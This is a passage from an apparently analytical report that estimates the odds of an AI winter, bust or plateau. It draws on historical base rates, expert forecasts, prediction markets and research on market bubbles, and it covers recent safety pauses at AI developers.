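The evidence on who pays favours the lower weights, because today's AI has far more customers and private money than AI had in the 1970s or 1980s. The 17% for infrastructure is also high for a class with no collapses, because Laplace's rule gives cautious figures when there are only four cases. If a researcher traced use and research after all of the roughly 150 busts in Warren and Gildea's count and found no collapse, the rule would give less than 1%. But the researcher might well find some, since the four cases here are all technologies that became famous by surviving.

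Using the investment test alone would give a very different result. All four infrastructure busts pass it, so the rule gives 5/6, or 83%, for that class. With a 30% weight on AI booms, the chance of a bust in which investment halves is about 60%. The true figure is probably much lower, because historians picked these four busts for their severity and the typical bust was milder.

### Three possible endings

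Ted Senator bases his forecast on a comparison between language models and expert systems. He argues that both capture knowledge, but people wrote expert systems' rules by hand, while language models learn from text on the internet. The knowledge in language models covers far more subjects, but nobody has checked all of it and it is hard to inspect. Both also need special hardware, which small manufacturers sold mainly to research laboratories in the 1980s, whereas some of the world's richest companies now make it and connect it to the rest of their computing.

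Large language models have attracted far more interest than expert systems did. Senator counted eight papers with "expert" in their titles at the first AAAI conference, in 1980, and 264 that named large language models in 2025, up from two in 2023. Corporate investment in AI rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to more than $252 billion in 2024. Senator also quotes an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. On that evidence, the late-1980s downturn looks like a serious warning.

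Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up, companies close their pilot projects and researchers avoid the term AI. He puts expert systems in this category. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do and make it one component of larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in this last category, despite what he calls "growing pains" after the 1990s.

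Disillusionment is close to a winter as defined here. Realism would probably be a plateau, since people keep using the technology while researchers turn to new ideas. Explosion fits continued progress, though it can include a financial bust, as it did with the internet. Senator thinks, and hopes, that a slow deflation is the most likely outcome for language models.

He was writing in 2025, before sales of coding agents took off. Anthropic's repeat business since then weakens the case for disillusionment but doesn't favour realism over explosion, since customers can be pleased with today's models whether or not the next ones are much better.

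### Published odds

Grunewald's 2023 estimate of a 5% chance of a winter by 2030 uses only the investment test, so his figure for a winter as defined here would presumably be lower. He thought the earlier winters came mainly from AI's failure to produce impressive results, and that companies would keep investing if the models worked. Self-driving cars supported his view, because investment seemed to hold up even after they missed the public's expectations. He thought the most likely causes of another winter were larger models no longer improving, models failing on unfamiliar problems, or developers running out of good data.

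He was right about demand, but he also expected products such as ChatGPT to become profitable within a year or two, and OpenAI is still losing a lot of money. He made his forecast before technology companies began borrowing heavily to build data centres. Investment has since risen so much that a fall of half is much easier to imagine. A 5% chance now looks too low for a fall of that size, though more reasonable for a full winter.

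Fenollosa calls a winter like the earlier ones "pretty much impossible" and suggests "AI autumn" for what might happen instead. His reasoning about the use of AI is strong, but he is too confident about progress. He expects researchers without capital to move to smaller, more efficient models and keep improving them. They probably would, but much of the recent improvement has come from more compute.

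The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a case for a collapse, though more of the AI bubble than of AI itself. It cites a Bain & Company estimate that companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for $500 billion of data centres a year, and would fall $800 billion short. The four largest builders have already passed $500 billion in 2026. The article also suggests that AI use by large firms might have peaked in 2025, but Anthropic's customer numbers make that hard to believe.

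Historians who expect a bust may still expect people to keep using the technology. All three experts in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* saw a bubble. One, David Sicilia, expected a messier end than the dot-com crash, with some parts of the industry failing while others lasted longer. Autumn 2026 fits his description so far, since neoclouds have struggled to borrow while Anthropic has raised a record sum.

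Some people use "winter" for something milder. Daniel Kokotajlo has predicted "a bit of an AI winter" if AI hasn't transformed the economy by the end of the decade, because developers can't keep multiplying their spending. He described progress tapering off, which counts as a plateau in this report.

Odds on a crash vary just as widely. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus on agreed criteria. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus gave him about 4% because he thought customers would keep paying for gradually improving products. Remmelt had earlier guessed 40% for a crash within a year, about 15 percentage points higher because his definition of a crash was vague, and said he would lower that guess once he had to use specific measures.

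Prediction markets offer little evidence about an AI winter, and the available prices are old. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* stood at 65% in April 2026. That market depends on whether economists come to agree that financial markets overvalued AI companies, which could happen without any drop in AI use. *Will an AI bubble pop cause the next depression?* stood at 44% in May 2026, but the market stays open until a depression happens, so the figure is not the chance of one by 2030. Each market seems to have had fewer than a hundred traders.

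Press warnings tend to overstate the risk of a market collapse. According to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), academics at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to analyse 795,964 articles from 170 years of The Economist. On average the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses happened about 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings tended to come before poor returns, especially for the Nasdaq. The researchers put the chance that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September 2026 as high as 97%, more than at the dot-com peak. That is strong evidence for a financial bust, but not much evidence about whether people will stop using AI.

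### What no earlier boom had

In earlier busts, companies that cut their research lost the people who did it. An AI developer can lay off staff and keep using its own models to write code and run experiments. This could soften a slump, but running the models would take chips that a developer short of money might prefer to use for paying customers.

Earlier builders also had less income from other businesses. The British railway companies of 1847 had little money beyond what came from fares and shareholders, whereas Alphabet can pay for data centres from search advertising. Onwurah recalls that after the dot-com crash a few cash-rich companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, bought potential rivals and grew into today's giants. The same companies now own much of AI's infrastructure, so a bust could leave them even larger.

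Developers have also begun to pause their own work for safety. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said that month that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Pauses this short hardly affect a trend measured over years. A longer pause could slow improvement in the best models while sales and construction continued, which did not happen in any of the earlier busts.

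Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* put the chance of a deliberate slowdown by the end of 2030 at 24% in September 2025. A "yes" requires deliberate action and an apparent pause of at least 12 months in AI's improvement, which could be shorter than the two years that define a plateau. Senator describes a harsher version, in which competing companies release AI without understanding its risks and cause a disaster. He thinks governments would then impose broad rules, and funding for research and applications would dry up. Past booms give no base rate for this scenario, which could end in a winter even if customers still wanted the product.
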